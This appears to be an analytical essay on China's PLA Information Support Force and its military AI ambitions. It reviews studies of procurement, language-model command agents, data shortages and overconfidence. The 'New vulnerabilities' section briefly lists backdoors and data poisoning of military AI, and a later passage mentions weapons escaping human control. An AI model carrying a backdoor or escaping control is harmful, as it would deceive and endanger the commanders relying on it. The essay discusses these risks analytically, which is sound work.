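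The vehicles' names allow some guesses about what they do. The cloud computing vehicle probably carries servers so that a field headquarters can process data after losing contact with a distant data center. The air-ground network vehicle probably relays data between aircraft and troops. "Digital intelligence" probably means data and AI rather than spying. The integrated information vehicle may combine reports from different sensors.

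Antennas are the main physical clue to what each vehicle does. A dish suggests a satellite link, and Burke identifies mobile satellite communications trucks in the column, which would give troops and theater commands secure connections. But antennas don't show how many processors a truck contains or whether its software works, so photographs are least informative about the two vehicles most relevant to AI, which are for cloud computing and digital intelligence.

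The official names of the Information Support Force's vehicles may also be unreliable. The Jamestown Foundation found that official reports did not match the equipment in the Cyberspace Force's formation at the same parade, and suspected deliberate deception. That finding does not cover the Information Support Force's vehicles.

### Computing power

No public figures exist for the force's own computing capacity. The June report describes staff "calling up computing power" (调动算力) at the start of an exercise but does not specify the amount, the chips used or their location. The parade showed that the force has a cloud computing vehicle, but not what the vehicle can do.

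Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. Chinese companies have made up part of the shortage by renting advanced chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licenses for such chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

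Neither fact shows how much the force has. The PLA could put its own needs ahead of companies' needs, and it is unlikely to process secret data in a foreign data center. The rule could still affect the PLA indirectly if Chinese companies take longer to develop models that the military wants to adapt.

The shortage of advanced chips also matters less for some tasks than for others. Rerouting a link, converting a format or storing a copy of data aboard a ship takes little computing power. Training a large AI model takes a great deal, and running one for many headquarters at once could too. Most of the improvements PLA Daily describes need little computing power, so the shortage would not have prevented them.

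### Data from outside the military

The PLA can also use data it did not collect. In one exercise described in the 2 August report, an unreported vessel appeared at the edge of the operating area. A duty officer brought in open-source information on the ship's identity, track and background, and the commander changed his plan.

Maud Descamps applies this idea to European civilian data in *Open by Design, Exposed by Default* (Institute for Security and Development Policy, 2026). She argues that datasets that look harmless separately can gain military value when combined. A haulage company's delivery records, for instance, reveal little about defence on their own, but combined with maps and mobile phone metadata they might show which port an army depends on and which roads its supplies would take. The same data could help to train AI. Descamps therefore regards acquiring civilian data in peacetime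 as a form of military preparation. She criticises the European Union because its separate rules on privacy, investment and research security do not account for the value of combined data.

She also cautions that military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology and data between civilian and military bodies, gives the military legal routes to civilian data but does not mean that companies pass on everything they hold. For example, a Chinese firm's possession of European shipping records is not evidence that the PLA has them.

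She argues convincingly about what combined data could reveal, but she does not show how much of this data the PLA obtains or uses. Combining foreign records from many industries would also require matching names and formats, which PLA units have found difficult with their own data. China's intelligence services may be better at it, and the Cyberspace Force, which spies on foreign networks, is more likely than the Information Support Force to collect such data.

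## The military AI that depends on these networks, and what Kania and others conclude

In most of the cases PLA Daily describes, people searched for, matched and interpreted the data. The PLA wants AI to do more of this work, especially in command. Elsa Kania wrote about that aim in 2017 and again in 2025, after the PLA had created the Information Support Force and language models had changed what Chinese officers hoped to build.

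### Kania's argument in 2017

Kania argued in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that the PLA hoped to overtake the US military through AI, after decades of mainly looking for American weaknesses to attack. The title refers to the point at which some PLA thinkers expected combat to become too fast for the human mind. Commanders would then have to move from being "in the loop", taking part in each decision, to being "on the loop", supervising automated decisions. Some air defense systems already work partly this way, because operators have little time to consider each incoming missile.

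The AI program AlphaGo had encouraged this thinking in 2016 by beating Lee Sedol, a leading player of the board game Go. PLA strategists took the result as evidence that a machine could plan a war. The comparison is weak because Go players see the whole board and follow the same rules, while commanders have to act on partial information, some of which the enemy has falsified.

Kania thought the PLA might be more willing than the US military to take humans out of the loop. Senior Chinese commanders tend to distrust their subordinates and use modern communications to bypass them and direct small units themselves. She thought AI could appeal to such commanders as a way around weak officers, but that they might also be reluctant to give up control to software. She concluded that full autonomy was unlikely soon. She also warned that the PLA might struggle to collect, manage and share the data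 needed to train military AI, and PLA Daily's 2026 articles support that warning.

Kania found no official PLA strategy for AI when she was writing. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), likewise reports that the PLA had issued no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare. The views these studies attribute to the PLA are therefore often those of particular officers and academics.

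### What Kania changed in 2025

*Command Confrontation* drops the idea of a battlefield singularity. Kania now calls the PLA's approach to human control relatively pragmatic, meaning that the PLA looks for whatever mix of people and machines gives it an advantage. She also describes command as less rigid than before. The top levels remain centralized, but the theater commands appear to be training lower-level commanders to use their initiative.

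Her most important addition is the Information Support Force. She writes that it "will likely become the center of gravity for PLA information-related capabilities", including efforts to integrate new technology. In military writing, a center of gravity is a source of strength on which everything else depends. She also says that the PLA likely designed the force to improve its network information systems, and that the force is likely taking on several kinds of information support.

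In one sentence she says without hedging that the force "will be the force behind the next stages" of progress in the PLA's command and intelligence systems. Her evidence does not justify that certainty, because it consists mainly of Xi's speeches and a February 2025 PLA Daily commentary, which set out what the force should do.

The term "center of gravity" also seems too broad. The Cyberspace Force conducts cyberattacks and, by Kania's own account, appears to provide the theater commands with signals intelligence, while the Aerospace Force controls satellites. The Information Support Force is more likely central to storing and moving data. That would still make it important for AI, because software used by several services needs data from all of them.

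Microsoft helped fund the project behind her paper, so the paper's recommendation that NATO expand its partnerships with leading technology companies warrants some caution. But her account of the PLA rests largely on Chinese publications that other researchers can consult.

### What the PLA asks companies to build

Procurement requests are better evidence of the PLA's plans than essays are, because the units that issue them intend to spend money. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, another CSET study, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) drew on more than 9,000 unclassified, AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find these in a larger collection, had the model translate them, and read a large subset themselves.

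The study's definition of "AI-related" includes data collection, virtual-reality equipment and autonomous vehicles, so the 9,000 requests were not all for separate AI systems. The study concentrates on command, communications, intelligence and targeting, and does not count the requests for each purpose. The original documents are no longer online and the researchers withheld references to them, so outsiders cannot easily check the quotations.

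For intelligence analysis, the PLA wanted software that could translate foreign broadcasts as they aired, recognize the voices of important leaders and translate Ukrainian documents. It also wanted algorithms to track ships by combining data from different sensors and to pick out submarines in sonar recordings. Most of the targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking targets, though a few were for assessing the damage after a strike.

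The requests for decision support were more ambitious. One was for software that would predict how certain types of events would develop, based on when, where and how they had occurred. Another was for a way to help commanders plan a response to major international events. A third was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

Some requests were closer to the Information Support Force's own work. They were for links between aircraft, ships and soldiers, ways to move data between networks, and tools for spotting unusual traffic. Better monitoring could have helped the communications unit in the Karakoram. Probasco and colleagues could not always tell whether the requested products would use AI. They also do not say which units issued the requests, and the force existed for only the last eight months of the study period.

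Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. Probasco and colleagues reasonably interpret this as a sign that the PLA is trying out many prototypes. Some of these will fail. The researchers acknowledge that a request cannot show whether the PLA received a working product or adopted it.

### Language models and command agents

A language model is software trained on huge amounts of text to interpret and write language. According to Kania, ChatGPT made PLA academics realize that China was still behind the leaders in AI. In March 2023 Hu Xiaofeng, a wargaming expert at the PLA's National Defense University, suggested using such models for data analysis and decision support. Chinese companies have since marketed their own military models, and Probasco and colleagues found requests to install models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

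In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) describes three stages of AI use in command, which he found in PLA Daily articles from 2023. In the first, a commander asks an AI model about past wars that resemble the present one. In the second, the commander gives general guidance and the model writes the reconnaissance plan, the firing plan or even the whole operational plan. In the third, AI dominates decisions from planning to combat.

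The PLA discussion cited AI's scores on American exams, including a bar exam score above those of 90 percent of candidates, as evidence that AI would reach the final stage. The scores were also the basis for its claim that AI had a good chance of surpassing most commanders. But an exam supplies all the necessary facts and has known answers, whereas a commander may not know where half the enemy's ships are.

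PLA researchers have also proposed command systems that use several AI agents. These agents are programs built on language models that carry out tasks in steps and can operate other software. One agent might sort intelligence reports while another drafts options and a third checks whether there is enough fuel for each. The agents would depend on the network much more than a chatbot answering questions about history, because they would need current data from several services. They could also pass on mistakes. If the first agent misidentified a ship, the others would base their work on that error.

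The papers on command agents that Kania cites date from 2024. One has "application conception" in its title, so it is better evidence of what its authors want to build than of what exists.

### Tests and systems in use

The most useful check on these ambitions is a review by Wang and colleagues of more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in PLA-related journals and newspapers. The researchers could read only the abstracts of some articles, and they had no reliable way to judge which papers mattered most to the military.

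The journals contain algorithms for nearly every part of an attack, including recognizing radar jamming, predicting what an enemy drone will do and assigning targets to weapons. But Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussions of using AI to speed up the whole cycle from observation to action, or to make many AI agents work together. They found no concrete applications or published results in either area.

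The uses they could document were more ordinary. Units of the army, navy and air force say they use AI to manage warehouses, and many Chinese reports describe its use in education and training. Managing a warehouse is easier than commanding a battle because the software can count the stock and nobody is trying to feed it false information.

Public evidence of combat-related AI comes mostly from tests. In January 2026 state television reported that researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology had enabled one operator to control more than 200 drones, which flew in formation and divided up reconnaissance tasks. Controlling drones is a much narrower task than commanding several services, and state television had an incentive to publicize a success.

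Kania makes a stronger claim about decision support, that developers have gradually moved some systems from wargames into operational use, "reportedly including" the university's War Skull (战颅). Her source is a 2020 article by the university itself, with a celebratory title about a victory in an "intelligent game field". The article is weak evidence that any headquarters uses War Skull.

The same caution applies to trade shows. At the 2024 Zhuhai airshow, a research institute of CETC, a state-owned defence electronics company, exhibited a joint command system that was supposed to process intelligence and assist commanders. The exhibit is evidence that CETC is marketing such a system, but not that the system works as described. Kania thinks real development is "almost certainly" more extensive than what is public. She is probably right, because the PLA would want to hide its best command software,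 but it could also be hiding failed projects.

### The promise of faster decisions

The senior colonel quoted by Wuthnow said commanders spent 85 percent of their time processing information and 15 percent considering operations, and he expected networks to reverse that split. His claim comes without a named study, so readers can't tell which commanders, if any, were timed or what counted as processing.

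The reversal would also be harder to achieve than it sounds. Suppose a commander spends 85 minutes processing information and 15 minutes considering what to do. If he still needs those 15 minutes, the network would have to cut processing to less than three minutes, a reduction of about 97 percent, to reverse the ratio. If he instead spends 15 minutes processing information and 85 minutes considering the operation, he may make a better decision, but he won't make it sooner.

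AI would probably help more with finding and classifying targets than with making tactical decisions. Wang and colleagues judge that existing systems are well suited to the first task, but that the second is harder because the software lacks a reliable model of physical causes, risks and the purpose of the mission. They assessed the models of late 2025, and AI has improved quickly since, so this limit may already matter less.

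Better AI models, however, would not remove many of the delays in the exercises PLA Daily described. Faster analysis would not have reconnected the drone that lost its network or shortened the air force unit's paperwork. AI might have matched the pilot's two names for one target, but common standards would have been a simpler fix.

### Too little data and too few skilled officers

The data shortage that worried Kania in 2017 has persisted. Wang and colleagues found PLA-affiliated researchers complaining that they had too little real-world data and that it was poorly integrated. The shortage is severe underwater, where sensors work less well, and in complex air combat. The researchers propose collecting more data, standardizing measurements, adding simulated data and designing models that can learn from fewer examples.

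The Information Support Force could help with standards and shared storage, but it cannot supply records of battles the PLA has never fought. Simulations can fill some of the gap, but a simulated American pilot behaves as Chinese programmers expect, so a model trained against it may do badly against a real pilot.

Since 2015, PLA leaders have also complained of "five incapables", meaning that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. Probasco and colleagues think this concern makes decision support especially attractive to the PLA.

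An officer who cannot judge a situation is unlikely to notice when the software is wrong about it. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College, whom Wang and colleagues cite, argues that users must know what to ask and understand the software's limits. He also wants clear rules on accountability, because a model cannot take responsibility for its recommendations. Other PLA authors propose standard courses and a library of worked examples. Kania thinks commanders have made real progress through a decade of more realistic training, although PLA commentaries still say the problem is not fully resolved.

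### New vulnerabilities

PLA writers also worry that AI would give enemies more to attack. An opponent could feed false signals, maps or videos to the software, exploit a hidden backdoor, or strike the computing centers and power plants that keep it running. Kania adds data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data used to train a model.

AI can also mislead commanders without enemy interference. PLA authors warn of "information cocoons", in which an algorithm keeps showing a commander the same kind of information until he overlooks other explanations. Language models sometimes produce made-up facts that can be hard to find without careful checking.

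Integration could make these failures worse. If the services keep separate systems, a false report of an American carrier may mislead only one headquarters. On a shared network, the report could reach all of them within seconds, and each might take the others' agreement as confirmation. Shared data could also expose the mistake if another service's radar showed empty sea, but the software or a staff officer would have to compare the sources independently.

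A misreading could also start or widen a war. Probasco and colleagues worry that systems that interpret world events from news and social media might misjudge an American signal meant to deter. They recommend talks with China on the responsible use of decision support, though they doubt the talks would produce binding agreements.

Analysts disagree about how seriously the PLA takes this danger. Wang and colleagues found little discussion of escalation or uncontrolled AI and suggest that these may be blind spots. Takagi found PLA authors warning about weapons that escape human control, unintended first strikes and combat that moves faster than political leaders can decide. The findings most likely differ because Takagi used the military theory articles in PLA Daily, while Wang and colleagues relied heavily on technical journals from a later period. Wang and colleagues accept that the PLA may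 discuss these subjects in classified publications, so their evidence for a blind spot is limited.

### Whether the PLA expects too much

Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, examined about 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023. Of these, 132 mentioned the military use of AI. Decision-making was the most common of the four main applications he counted, with 40 articles, followed by unmanned weapons with 27. Only 10 dealt with situational awareness, although good decisions depend on it.

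His article's title asks whether the PLA overestimates AI, and his answer is mixed. He finds the PLA "deeply aware of the dangers and limitations of AI". PLA writers point out, for example, that intercepted communications lack the labels many training methods need, and that enemy deception mixes false data with true. They also acknowledge that methods that work for internet companies may fail in war.

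Some of them think these problems will disappear once AI creates new forms of war. They compare the problems to the horse manure that covered London's streets until cars replaced carriages. The analogy doesn't suit networks very well, because cars still needed good roads, and a military that relied more on AI would need more data and better connections than the PLA has now.

Takagi concludes that the potential of the PLA's approach is unknown, and he gives historical examples on both sides. Air power theorists of the 1920s claimed that bombing alone could win wars, and the Second World War proved them wrong. But in 1940 Germany defeated France, which had more and better tanks, because the Germans had a better theory of how to use them. Takagi's survey shows that PLA authors know the risks, but it can't show whether the people who buy and use the software take their advice.
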